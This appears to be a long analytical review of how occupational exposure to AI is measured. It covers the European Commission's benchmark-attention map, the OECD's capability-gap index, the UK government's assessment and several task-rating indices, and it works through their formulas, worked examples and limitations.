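*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) linked 328 benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 59 work tasks, and the tasks to 119 ISCO occupations. It used abilities as the intermediate step because benchmarks and work tasks have little in common. Few jobs involve playing Go, for example, but many require the planning and learning needed to play it well. The 14 abilities, which are broader than O\*NET's 52, include attention and search, comprehension and expression, navigation, and "mind modelling", which means working out what others believe and want.

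Tolan and colleagues linked tasks to occupations using two surveys that ask workers, mostly in Europe, how often they do things such as reading invoices or lifting people. They took the remaining data from O\*NET and rescaled all the answers to run from 0 to 1.

Six annotators, from a team that spanned sociology, psychology, computer science and economics, judged which abilities each task requires. They were to mark an ability only if nobody could do the task without it. Following the Delphi method, they worked in two rounds and discussed the first round's results before the second. Average agreement rose from 81% to 88%, and the average number of abilities per task fell from 6.0 to 5.3.

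Some disagreement remained, so Tolan and colleagues counted an ability if at least two of the six annotators had marked it. Under this low threshold, navigation and "attention and search" count equally for carrying heavy loads, even though all six annotators marked the first and only two marked the second. A separate group of AI researchers linked the benchmarks to abilities, again marking only what was absolutely necessary. Tolan and colleagues describe no second round or voting rule for that step.

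To see how much the annotators' disagreement affected the ranking, the researchers shifted the vote counts down and up by one standard deviation and ranked the occupations again. The table gives percentiles, where 100 is the most exposed occupation.

| Occupation | Published rank | Fewer abilities per task | More abilities per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers and analysts | 98 | 99 | 88 |
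| General office clerks | 80 | 86 | 66 |
| Train drivers | 72 | 97 | 25 |
| Medical doctors | 71 | 72 | 72 |
| Retail and wholesale managers | 37 | 19 | 86 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 23 | 30 | 30 |
| Cleaners | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The published ranks of train drivers and retail managers depend mainly on where the annotators set the cutoff, so a forecast for either job should not rely on this map. The ranks of doctors and cleaners hardly change with the cutoff.

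With the document counts written out, which the article's own formula leaves implicit, the calculation is

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_b r_{bj}\, n_b}{\sum_k \sum_b r_{bk}\, n_b} \qquad \text{exposure}_o = \sum_{j=1}^{14} w_{oj}\, a_j$$

Here $n_b$ is benchmark $b$'s share of the documents, and $r_{bj}$ is 1 if the benchmark requires ability $j$ and 0 if not. So $a_j$ is the ability's share of research attention. The weight $w_{oj}$ measures how much occupation $o$ relies on the ability, and each occupation's weights sum to 1.

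That last condition lowers the scores of jobs that combine a well-researched ability with a neglected one. If vision gets 20% of research attention and handling objects gets 5%, someone who only screens images for offensive content scores 0.20. A surgeon who relies equally on both abilities scores 0.125, although eyesight matters just as much in the surgeon's job.

### Attention instead of scores

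The document counts come from AI Topics, an archive of news, blog posts and research papers kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. For each benchmark and year, Tolan and colleagues counted the documents a search returned and divided by the total. The resulting series tracks effort and interest. It contains no test scores, so a rise does not mean that AI has improved.

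Tolan and colleagues themselves write that intensity "is not an indication of progress". But they also assume that high intensity goes with breakthroughs that will soon have practical uses, and descriptions of the method have not always distinguished intensity from progress. Tolan and colleagues' 2020 working paper described the same 328 benchmarks as a way to evaluate progress. In a guide to the method, *Anticipating the impact of AI on occupations* (2025), Dessart, Fernandez Macias and Gomez Gutierrez write that AI has "the largest impact" on occupations such as engineers, but the method found only that engineers' work relies on abilities that AI researchers write about a lot.

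An invented example shows how far attention and performance can diverge. One benchmark tests reading and the other tests mind modelling.

| Year | Reading: documents | Reading: best score | Mind modelling: documents | Mind modelling: best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 85% | 20 | 31% |
| 2 | 90 | 95% | 60 | 32% |
| 3 | 20 | 97% | 150 | 32% |

As the reading benchmark saturates, researchers move to the harder benchmark for mind modelling, and mind modelling's share of research attention rises from 12% to 88%. The Commission's method would then rate negotiators as much more exposed than before and proofreaders as much less exposed, even though AI has nearly mastered reading and has made almost no progress at inferring people's intentions.

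Both parts of the example happen in practice. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how most researchers stop paying attention to a task once they consider it solved, while a few keep trying to gain the last hundredth of a percent. Attention can also jump for reasons unrelated to progress on the task. A test of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects became popular after researchers started using it to argue for one kind of neural network over another. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes three reasons a benchmark's best score may stop rising: the technology has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or the score has reached its ceiling. Counting documents can help identify lost interest, but we can't use the count to distinguish a stalled technology from a solved problem.

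Attention to a benchmark can fall because researchers have moved to a harder one. Grouping benchmarks by ability reduces this problem. When researchers moved from the GLUE language tests to the harder SuperGLUE, they were still working on language, so a list that includes both tests would show no decline. This works only if someone keeps adding the new tests. Attention also doesn't always fall once programs master a test. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gained attention between 2009 and 2018, although programs could read the digits almost perfectly for much of that time.

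The counts are also noisy. Go has by far the largest share of attention, at 17%, compared with 3% for the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. DRIVE, a small set of retinal photographs, has 5%, which is 67 times the share of SQuAD, a well-known reading test. Many of the DRIVE hits are probably documents about driving, and the verb "go" has probably inflated the board game's count. Tolan and colleagues checked the counts against Google searches and found a correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 among benchmarks that people searched for at all. This supports using the counts to measure attention, but it doesn't show that they track performance.

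### What rose in each version

*Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (Casas, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2026) kept the map's 14 abilities and expanded nearly everything else in it.

| | 2021 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 328 | 352 |
| Work tasks | 59 | 108 |
| ISCO occupations | 119 | 127 |
| Years of research covered | 2008–2018 | 2008–2024 |
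| Abilities gaining most attention | Visual processing; attention and search | Attention and search; comprehension and expression; logical reasoning |
| Occupations | Ranked for 2018 only | Exposure rose in every group |

In the first version, comprehension and expression, quantitative and logical reasoning, planning, and emotional control all lost a little of their share of AI research between 2008 and 2018. But Tolan and colleagues note that investment in AI research was doubling every one to two years, so work on all of these abilities was still growing. Mind modelling and metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own competence) attracted almost no research, perhaps because there were few suitable benchmarks.

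Electrotechnology engineers topped the 2018 ranking of occupations by exposure to AI, followed by database and network professionals, software developers, other engineers, and mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians. Finance professionals were at the 94th percentile, lawyers at the 73rd, nurses at the 24th and waiters at the 4th. The article gives no earlier ranking, so it doesn't show which occupations had moved up.

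The growth in vision research had little effect on any occupation's score. Annotators marked few of the 59 tasks as needing visual processing, partly because they often chose sensorimotor interaction instead. The task list also had no category for navigation. Most exposure came through abilities that deal with ideas. Drivers' low rank therefore partly reflects gaps in the task list, which is one reason to prefer the direct evidence on driving.

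The 2026 version does follow occupations over time. Casas and colleagues find that exposure increased exponentially in all occupational categories from 2008 to 2024, with high-skilled occupations more exposed than elementary ones such as cleaning and labouring. They explain that the increase is broad because the abilities behind it, which are attention and search, comprehension, and logical reasoning, are used to process information and solve problems, and nearly every job involves some of that.

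### Exponential growth of what?

Every occupation's score is a weighted average of the same 14 research series. If the number of documents on every ability doubled every two years, every occupation's score would double too, growing 256-fold over 16 years even if no model improved.

Whether the scores grow at all depends on whether the series counts documents or shares. Suppose there are only two abilities, comprehension and handling objects. A clerk's work is 70% comprehension and 30% handling, and a cleaner's is 20% and 80%. Documents on comprehension rise from 100 to 800, and those on handling from 50 to 200.

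| | Clerk | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Counting documents | 85 to 620 (× 7.3) | 60 to 320 (× 5.3) |
| Counting shares | 0.57 to 0.62 | 0.40 to 0.32 |

Calculated from the same research record, the cleaner's exposure quintuples if research is measured by volume and falls by a fifth if it is measured by shares. Shares cannot produce a sustained exponential rise, because no occupation can score higher than the share of the most popular ability. An exponential increase across all occupations over 16 years is therefore best read as growth in the total volume of AI research, which raises every occupation's score through the weights.

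This makes the exponential curve a poor basis for forecasting. No level on the curve marks the point at which AI can do a clerk's work, so extending it to 2028 gives a larger number but does not show when AI will reach that point. The curve also cannot be compared with METR's doubling times, which track performance. The differences between occupations are more informative than the rise they share. If research on language and reasoning grows faster than research on handling objects, clerks' measured exposure will rise further above cleaners' under either way of counting.

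### Whether attention gives early warning

If researchers crowd into a field before it produces results, counting their papers could show earlier than benchmark scores which occupations will become exposed. Tolan and colleagues cite machine translation and object recognition as areas where intense research went together with undeniable progress. They add that the areas with the most attention are usually those where people believe breakthroughs "are being made or about to be made". Where breakthroughs are already being made, attention follows performance, so paper counts would not reveal exposure any earlier.

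The 2021 version allows a rough test of whether an ability's rising share of research predicts progress, because its data stop in 2018, before large language models became widely useful. The share was rising for visual processing and for attention and search. It was falling for comprehension and logical reasoning, yet some of the most dramatic advances of the following years came in language and mathematics.

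The level of attention was a better predictor. The five most researched abilities at the time included the three that lead the 2026 version, along with visual processing and conceptualisation. But three matches from five abilities out of 14 are only modest evidence, and the 2026 list also measures attention. Tolan and colleagues did suggest in 2021 that large language models might change communication and comprehension at work, but they based that on the models and the money invested in them, not on the document counts.

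Cantarella and colleagues compare attention and performance more directly. Their publication counts also come from AI Topics, but they searched for words from O\*NET's definitions of capabilities instead of the names of benchmarks. Across capabilities within occupations, these counts and their benchmark-based measure have a correlation of only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Even this correlation may be inflated, since both measures use the same O\*NET importance ratings as weights.

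Stamina had the highest attention score, at 0.60, ahead of speech clarity and originality. Cantarella and colleagues take this as a sign of interest in robots and the automation of physical work. It could also be a result of their broad search terms. For example, their search for inductive reasoning accepted any document that contained both "combine" and "information".

Across whole occupations, the two measures have a correlation of 0.79, and mathematicians rank first and textile pressers last on both. Research attention can therefore substitute for scores in a rough ranking of jobs, much as a simple measure of cognitive content could for the Felten index. But it is a poor substitute for identifying which ability is driving the change, which is necessary for forecasting which jobs will rise next.

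Neither comparison establishes whether research attention or benchmark gains come first. A proper test would check whether attention to an ability in one year predicts gains in its benchmark scores two or three years later, controlling for the earlier scores. It would also check whether past gains predict attention equally well. Neither Tolan and colleagues nor Cantarella and colleagues ran such a test. Cantarella and colleagues' main measure could not have shown attention to a field declining, because it is a running total of all documents since 2011.

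Any lead that research attention had over performance has probably shortened. Most of the benchmarks in the 2021 map had specific goals that a specialised system could pursue, so papers about a benchmark were a fair sign of work on that ability. A company that trains one general model may improve its reading, planning and arithmetic together, and publish little about how. The publication data also lag. The series that Casas and colleagues published in March 2026 ends in 2024, so attention would have to lead performance by well over a year to give any warning, whereas the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores took only six months.

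## The OECD's gap between AI capability and job requirements

The Felten index and the Commission's map both treat an occupation's need for an ability as a weight, so judges look more exposed as AI gets better at reasoning. The OECD treats it as a threshold, so judges are less exposed if their work requires better reasoning than AI is capable of. The choice matters because judges are among the 20 most exposed occupations in two versions of the Felten index and among the least exposed in the OECD's measure.

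### Nine ladders

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025, after five years of work with more than 50 experts. They cover nine domains, each with a ladder of five levels. Level 1 stands for problems that AI solved long ago, such as keyword search, and level 5 for AI that matches every aspect of the human ability. Experts placed the best AI systems of November 2024 on each ladder, using test results where they had them and their own judgment elsewhere. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these levels:

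| Domain | Level in November 2024 | What AI still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Sound analytical reasoning, and learning as it goes |
| Social interaction | 2 | Good perception of other people, and a sense of identity |
| Problem solving | 2 | Reliable solutions to problems described in everyday words |
| Creativity | 3 | Intentions of its own, and judgment of its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Evaluating its own knowledge |
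| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Learning step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Handling varied objects amid clutter and movement |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Multi-step tasks and reliable work with people |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3. The OECD attributes this to how it built the scales, with past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones. A rating of 3 does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability.

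No single system has this profile. AI gets a 3 for creativity because of AlphaZero, a Google game-playing program that found surprising strategies, while language models typically reach only 2. AI gets a 2 for problem solving because of planning and logic programs that outperform people in narrow areas such as logistics. The OECD put language models at level 3 for handling problems in ordinary language, but closer to level 1 for the kinds of problem they could solve. AI's ratings could therefore match a job's requirements even if no single system had all the necessary abilities.

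### How the gap works

In May 2026 the OECD introduced an exposure measure that rates what occupations require on the same nine scales as AI capabilities. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* had outlined the method. People who know the jobs judge the levels required for a representative sample of occupations and tasks, and AI tools and statistical inference extend those judgments to the rest of O\*NET. The AI Capability Gap index measures how far AI falls short of the requirements, so a lower number means higher exposure.

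In its simplest form, the gap for occupation $o$ is

$$G_o = \sum_{d=1}^{9} \max(0,\; R_{od} - A_d)$$

where $R_{od}$ is the level the occupation requires in domain $d$ and $A_d$ is AI's current level. The maximum ensures that a surplus in one domain cannot make up for a shortfall in another. The OECD's results reach 6.4 for one group of occupations, which fits a sum better than an average, since an average gap on five-level ladders could not exceed 4.

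The OECD's example is a teacher who adapts lessons to different pupils. It tentatively put this task at level 5 for language, 4 for problem solving and 5 for social interaction. AI was at levels 3, 2 and 2, so it fell short by 2, 2 and 3 levels, or 7 in total before counting the other six domains. That is more than the 5.8 that the 2026 index gives for educational occupations as a group. The group's figure may be lower because the group includes less demanding jobs and adapting lessons is one of the harder things teachers do. The OECD may also have revised its levels or combined them differently.

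If AI's problem solving rises by one level, the teacher's gap falls from 7 to 6, and AI still cannot do the job. The same advance matters more for an occupation that is only one level short. The table compares four domains and assumes that AI meets the requirements in the other five. The job requirements are invented, except for the teacher's first three levels.

| | Language | Problem solving | Social interaction | Manipulation | Gap | Gap if problem solving rises | Gap if manipulation rises |
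|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI, November 2024* | *3* | *2* | *2* | *2* | | | |
| Bookkeeping clerk | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Financial analyst | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hotel cleaner | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

The OECD found a similar pattern for real occupations. According to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?*, one more level of AI cognitive capability would extend exposure beyond clerical work to computing, mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

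### The smallest and largest gaps

Of roughly 900 occupations, billing clerks, word processors, file clerks, data entry keyers, and bookkeeping and auditing clerks have gaps at or near zero. Chief executives, ophthalmologists, firefighters, psychiatrists, lawyers, judges and anaesthesiologists have some of the largest gaps.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
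| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Wealth Professional says the clerks face an immediate risk of displacement, a stronger claim than the OECD makes. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD does not intend the index to predict automation or job loss. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI* reported in December 2026 that surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries did not point to widespread displacement by AI so far.

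The OECD's ranking resembles those made before the current wave of AI. The International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) reports that older measures of computerisation found repetitive, lower-paid work most at risk, while recent measures based on AI capabilities give higher scores to "brain work". The OECD's measure is recent and based on capabilities, but it puts lawyers among the least exposed.

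The strangest result is for food preparation, whose gap is less than half that of legal work, although language models already draft legal documents and hardly anyone has tested whether robots can cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most versions of the Felten index, by contrast, rank cafeteria attendants among the least exposed occupations. The OECD's method gives kitchen work a low total because the work requires high levels of capability in only a few domains, while legal work requires them in many.

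The index measures how far AI falls short of being able to do a whole job. Exposure is broader because it also includes AI speeding up some of the job's tasks. For example, the gap for lawyers could be large even if a lawyer could hand half of the week's drafting to AI.

Rai's worry about the Felten index also applies to the OECD's gap. AI's level is 2 or 3 in every domain, so most of the difference between two occupations' gaps must come from the occupations' requirements rather than from AI's capabilities.

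### When one missing capability blocks the job

A total gap also doesn't show which capabilities fall short. Suppose AI meets every requirement of a kitchen job except manipulation, where it is two levels short. For a market research job, it is one level short in each of language, problem solving and metacognition. The total gap is 2 for the kitchen job and 3 for the research job, so the kitchen worker looks more exposed. But if AI advances by one level in every domain, it will meet the requirements of the research job but not the kitchen job.

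Averaging makes this worse. The kitchen job's average gap over nine domains is 0.22, which looks negligible, but a robot that drops every third plate can't do the job, however well it understands the orders. For whole jobs, the largest single shortfall is more informative than the total. It is 2 for the kitchen job and 1 for the research job, which ranks them correctly.

The OECD's 2025 plan distinguishes work that AI could in principle automate fully, because it has all the required capabilities, from work for which it has only some of them and would need a human partner. The plan also describes some occupations as more exposed to language and reasoning systems and others as more exposed to robotics and machine vision. Anyone using the measure for a particular occupation should therefore look at the nine separate gaps.

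The OECD's capability scales leave out some obstacles to automation. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may want to deal with a person and institutions may require a human to be accountable. An AI system at level 5 in every domain could write an excellent judgment but would not have the legal authority to sentence anyone. A zero gap is therefore weaker evidence about jobs with legal responsibility than about data entry.

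### Looking 5 to 10 years ahead

The OECD wants governments to use the measure to anticipate what AI will do to jobs, skills and education within 5 to 10 years. The index measures only current gaps, so looking ahead requires raising AI's levels and recalculating them, as in the table above. The OECD's results indicate which occupations' requirements AI would come closer to meeting after a one-level advance, but not when that advance would happen.

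To predict when AI will meet a job's requirements, a forecaster would need to know how long AI takes to move up a level. The OECD's November 2024 ratings cover only one point in time, so they don't show a rate of progress. A second set would give only a rough rate, because AI can improve in a domain for years without reaching the next level. Language models were at the very bottom of level 3 for language, and a slightly stricter panel could have rated them level 2.

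Ratings like these go out of date quickly. The experts judged GPT-4o and an early preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they considered too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. Part of that level is solving word problems in mathematics and science like those on standardised tests. AI can almost certainly do this now, since GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The level also includes reasoning about people's intentions and about ethics, so it is less clear whether AI has fully reached level 3. Still, some of the one-level cognitive advance has probably happened already, and any gap calculated from the 2024 ratings will be too large for programmers and financial analysts.

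The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes plans for a first update at the start of 2026, monthly expert surveys, and a study of where breakthroughs might come next. Regular updates would help more than a better formula.

Updating would not make the levels equivalent across ladders. For example, AI is supposed to overcome hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact, at level 5 on the knowledge ladder. But it is supposed to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3 on the metacognition ladder, and to think critically only at level 5 on the language ladder. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to make these levels consistent. The ladders also differ in whether they compare AI with average people or with experts.

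Adding up levels assumes that they are all the same size. Suppose AI is two levels short of a translator's job in language, where each level takes two years, and one level short of a cook's job in manipulation, where a level takes ten years. The cook has the smaller gap, but AI would meet the translator's requirements six years earlier. Only a gap of zero avoids this problem, because AI then meets every requirement, however far apart the levels are.

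### The UK government's assessment

The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 28, 2026) begins with the speed of AI progress, which the OECD's index leaves out. It judges that AI is improving rapidly in coding, cybersecurity and research, where the length and complexity of tasks that AI agents can do have doubled about every seven months. That figure comes from METR, whose re-estimate that month gave a much shorter doubling time for recent years. The assessment also cites a test of more than 1,300 professional tasks, which took experts seven hours on average. The best model's work was at least as good as the experts' on nearly half of them.

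The government used estimates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to assess what these trends mean for the workforce. The IMF estimates that about 70% of UK workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with around 60% in the United States. Its exposure index draws on the 2021 Felten index, which has no time trend, so the 70% would stay the same even if the length of tasks AI can complete started doubling every month. The assessment therefore doesn't show how the trends affect workers' exposure.

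The IMF addresses blocking differently from the OECD. It splits exposed workers by "complementarity", which depends on factors such as responsibility for other people and the consequences of errors. About 35% of UK workers are in exposed jobs with high complementarity, where AI is more likely to assist them, and 32% are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, where it is more likely to take over tasks. The split relies on judgments about what society will allow, which may change as people get used to AI.

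The government found some signs that AI has affected hiring. In one study of UK job postings, occupations one standard deviation higher in exposure had 3.9% fewer postings, starting about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but postings returned to their original level after about 20 months. McKinsey found that between 2022 and 2025 job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations and 21% in less exposed ones. The number of people aged 16 to 24 working in computer programming fell by 44% in 2024.

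The assessment does not attribute these declines to AI. Exposure does not mean that firms have adopted AI, and only about one in five used it or planned to. Exposed sectors such as finance and professional services are also sensitive to interest rates, which began rising before ChatGPT was released. Hospitality, which has relatively low exposure, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025.

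The government acknowledged that the evidence did not show whether the rapid gains would spread beyond a few domains or whether AI had caused the changes in hiring. It also could not predict with much confidence which occupations face the greatest risk of displacement, how many new jobs AI will create, or how quickly workers can move into them. Its AI and the Future of Work Unit plans to track capabilities, adoption, exposure scores and job postings together, which would at least show whether hiring changes after AI improves at the relevant tasks.

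## Rating tasks again as models improve

To update the OECD's index, experts have to place AI on its nine ladders again. Researchers who have people or language models rate task descriptions directly can simply repeat the ratings when better models come out. Comparing two rounds should show which occupations AI is advancing on fastest, but the raters and the rules usually change between rounds too, and this can move an occupation's score as much as several years of AI progress.

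### Halving the time

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote the rubric behind many later studies. Raters had to decide whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality, meaning that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. They gave each task one of three labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves less than half the time or makes the result worse.
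- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone cannot halve the time, but software built on top of it could. This includes image tools, which some later studies label E3.

The researchers call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the raters' estimates.

If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shares of an occupation's tasks in the second and third classes, then

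$$\text{exposure} = e_1 + \delta\, e_2$$

where $\delta$ is the credit given to tasks that need added software. Eloundou and colleagues report results for credits of 0, ½ and 1, and mostly use ½.

Public relations specialists scored 67% with no credit for E2 tasks and 81% with half credit. Those scores would fit 18 tasks, with 12 in E1, five in E2 and one unexposed, in which case full credit would give 94%. The credit matters more for most other occupations. Across all tasks, human raters put 15% in E1 and 32% in E2. By their ratings, 3% of US workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% did with added software and image tools.

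E2 is therefore an implicit forecast. Much of the software did not exist in 2023, so raters had to imagine what developers would build. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, counts "likely future software developments". But the forecast has no date, because the researchers declined to predict when the tools would arrive. When E2 tasks get half credit, an occupation's score mixes what AI could do in 2023 with what it might do later.

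### How reliable the first ratings were

Eloundou and colleagues used two sets of raters. One was the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and the other was GPT-4. Both put about 15% of tasks in E1, but the published figures imply that GPT-4 chose only about a third of the tasks that people had put there. The two sets agreed on whether the label was E1 for 81% of tasks, but two raters picking 15% of tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. Agreement was much better for whole occupations and when E2 counted too.

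GPT-4 also rated every task mathematicians do as directly exposed to a 2023 chatbot, which was far too high a rating. When the researchers slightly reworded its instructions, the average occupation's score fell from 0.33 to 0.26, even though no model had changed. A difference of 0.07 between scores from different years could therefore come from wording alone.

### Four stages of AI under the same rules

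*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the raters and the rules fixed. Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the same work against descriptions of four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents.

Another step came first. A language model split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated each one's share of the task's time. Preparing a tax return, for example, involves reviewing the client's documents, computing taxable income and authorising the return for submission. The raters then judged how much time AI could save on each subtask, whether AI could complete it alone, and whether a person would keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expertise. The score for a task is

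$$E = \frac{A + B + (100 - C)}{3}$$

where $A$ is the percentage of time saved, $B$ the percentage of the task AI could complete alone and $C$ the percentage on which people keep an advantage.

Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 at the first stage to 27 with chatbots, 36 with reasoning models and 45 with agents. The table shows the increase, in points, for some of the occupations with the largest and smallest changes.

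| Occupation | Machine learning to reasoning models | Reasoning models to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | +53.3 | +11.4 |
| Proofreaders | +51.1 | +8.1 |
| Software developers | +46.5 | +10.6 |
| Medical transcriptionists | +45.2 | +12.7 |
| Database administrators | +44.8 | +14.0 |
| Miscellaneous office support workers | +39.4 | +19.1 |
| Roofers | +7.0 | +2.5 |
| Housekeeping cleaners | +6.7 | +4.7 |
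| Dishwashers | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Programmers had the largest increase overall, but among the ten occupations that rose most, the increase due to agents was largest for office support workers. That makes sense, since much of their work is operating ordinary software, which chatbots could not do. It also fits METR's finding that computer use started far behind coding but was improving quickly.

Recent models produced all of these ratings from descriptions of successive breakthroughs, rather than at four different dates, so some rise from stage to stage was almost guaranteed, though not its size. The models' ratings differed most for agents. OpenAI's model gave the highest average for the first stage and the lowest for the last, while Anthropic's did the opposite. The nine points that agents add are therefore less certain than the order of the occupations, which was very similar across the three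 models.

Dominski and colleagues then compared the increases in exposure with US employment data for the first halves of 2023 and 2026. Occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose a detectable number of workers overall. But for every extra 12 points of exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to occupations with similar workforces. The decline was concentrated among young people without a degree. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer young people rather than laying more off.

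The biggest capability gains did not coincide with the biggest losses. Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimated decline, and customer service representatives alone account for about a quarter. Computer and mathematical occupations, whose exposure rose by 53 points on average, account for 2%. Part of the estimate also comes from the comparison group, because employment among young workers held steady or grew in less exposed fields such as healthcare.

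The researchers do not claim that AI caused the decline. The same comparison for the years before ChatGPT doesn't show this pattern, which is some evidence against a long-running trend. But accounting for remote work removes up to half of the decline, and periods ending in 2025 show a fall of only 3–5%, so the 8% figure depends on the first two quarters of 2026.

### The ILO's two indices

The International Labour Organization published task ratings in 2023 and revised them in 2025. GPT-4 produced the first ratings by scoring the task descriptions in ISCO. For the revision, described in *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland, who gave 52,558 ratings of 2,861 tasks from their own broad occupational groups. Experts reviewed a large sample of the tasks over several rounds. The researchers then fed the human scores into an AI model,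 which predicted scores for the remaining Polish tasks and for those in ISCO.

Clerical jobs had the highest exposure in both years. The main change was that some highly digitised jobs in media, software and finance became more exposed as generative AI got better at specialised professional and technical tasks. In the 2025 index, one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and 3.3% are in the most exposed category. That category includes 4.7% of employed women and 2.4% of employed men.

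The increase for digitised jobs could reflect better AI, but the method also changed. One model produced the first scores, while the second set drew on workers who knew the tasks and had had two more years to try AI. Gmyrek and colleagues say the update incorporates users' growing familiarity with the tools. But software jobs also rose sharply in the study by Dominski and colleagues, where the rules did not change, so at least that part of the increase probably reflects better AI.

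### Cognizant's forecast for 2032

Few exposure studies make predictions that anyone can check. One exception comes from Cognizant, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI and so has a commercial interest in dramatic results. It commissioned the forecasting firm Oxford Economics to estimate generative AI's economic impact on the United States over ten years (AIwire, 2024). Cognizant put exposure at about 50% for the most exposed jobs, such as programming and credit analysis, and expected it to reach 80% for some jobs by 2032.

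In January 2026, Cognizant rated about 18,000 tasks again. Its *New work, new world* reports that the average exposure score had reached 39%, 30% above the company's forecast for 2032.

| | 2023 | Forecast for 2032 | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposure score | about 12% | about 30% | 39% |
| Tasks AI could fully automate | 1% | 12% | 10% |
| Tasks AI could partially or mostly assist | 15% | 31% | nearly 40% |
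| Construction and extraction jobs | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| Transportation and material moving jobs | 6% | 15% | 25% |

The first two averages are inferred from Cognizant's statements that 39% is 30% above the forecast and that scores are rising by 9 a year instead of 2, assuming the 30, 9 and 2 are percentage points.

The forecast was too slow. The share of tasks that AI could assist had already passed the level forecast for 2032. The share it could fully automate had not, but it was well above the roughly 5% that steady growth would have produced by 2026. The assistance categories also leave raters more room for judgment, since two people can easily disagree about whether AI's help with a repair is "minimal" or "partial".

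Cognizant says it used the same method both times, with an AI model classifying tasks on a five-point scale and staff correcting the results. But the first forecast was about generative AI, while the revision also counts agents, image understanding and new equipment, such as AI glasses that could help a plumber find a leak. Agents and better vision are real advances, but including the glasses partly reflects a broader idea of what counts as AI assistance. Cognizant also does not name the model that made the first classifications, and a newer one may simply rate tasks as more exposed.

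Rating the AI of 2023 again under the 2026 rules would separate these effects, but Cognizant reports no such test. The closest substitute is the study by Dominski and colleagues, which kept its rules fixed and still found a large increase in average exposure, 18 points between chatbots and agents. The increase in Cognizant's figures was 27 points, but the two scales differ, so the nine-point difference does not measure the effect of Cognizant's changes.

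Cognizant also publishes a "velocity score", which is the new annual increase in a job's exposure minus the increase it originally expected. The score therefore measures forecast error rather than speed. Exposure in computer and mathematical occupations rose from 32% to 67%, well above the average increase, but Cognizant lists them under "jobs that will change more slowly" because it had expected an even larger one.

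### An index that researchers can run again

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel and colleagues, November 2026) presents an index designed to be revised regularly. Seven fairly small language models that anyone can download rated 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The rubric describes a 2026 agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in office software through the worker's own account. Each model was given up to five passages from news articles or research abstracts, along with workplace survey data, and had to base its rating on the most time-consuming part of the task.

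Each release is dated, and earlier ones remain available for comparison. To keep costs down, the models rate a task again only when the five best passages about it change. A new rubric or set of models would still require rating every task again.

The index's average exposure across occupations was 0.30, down from 0.35 in GPT-4's original 2023 ratings, even though models have improved since then. The average fell because the new raters gave E2 to only 12–24% of tasks, while GPT-4 had given it to 41%. The number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5 therefore depends heavily on how much E2 tasks count toward the score.

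| Credit for tasks that need added software | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

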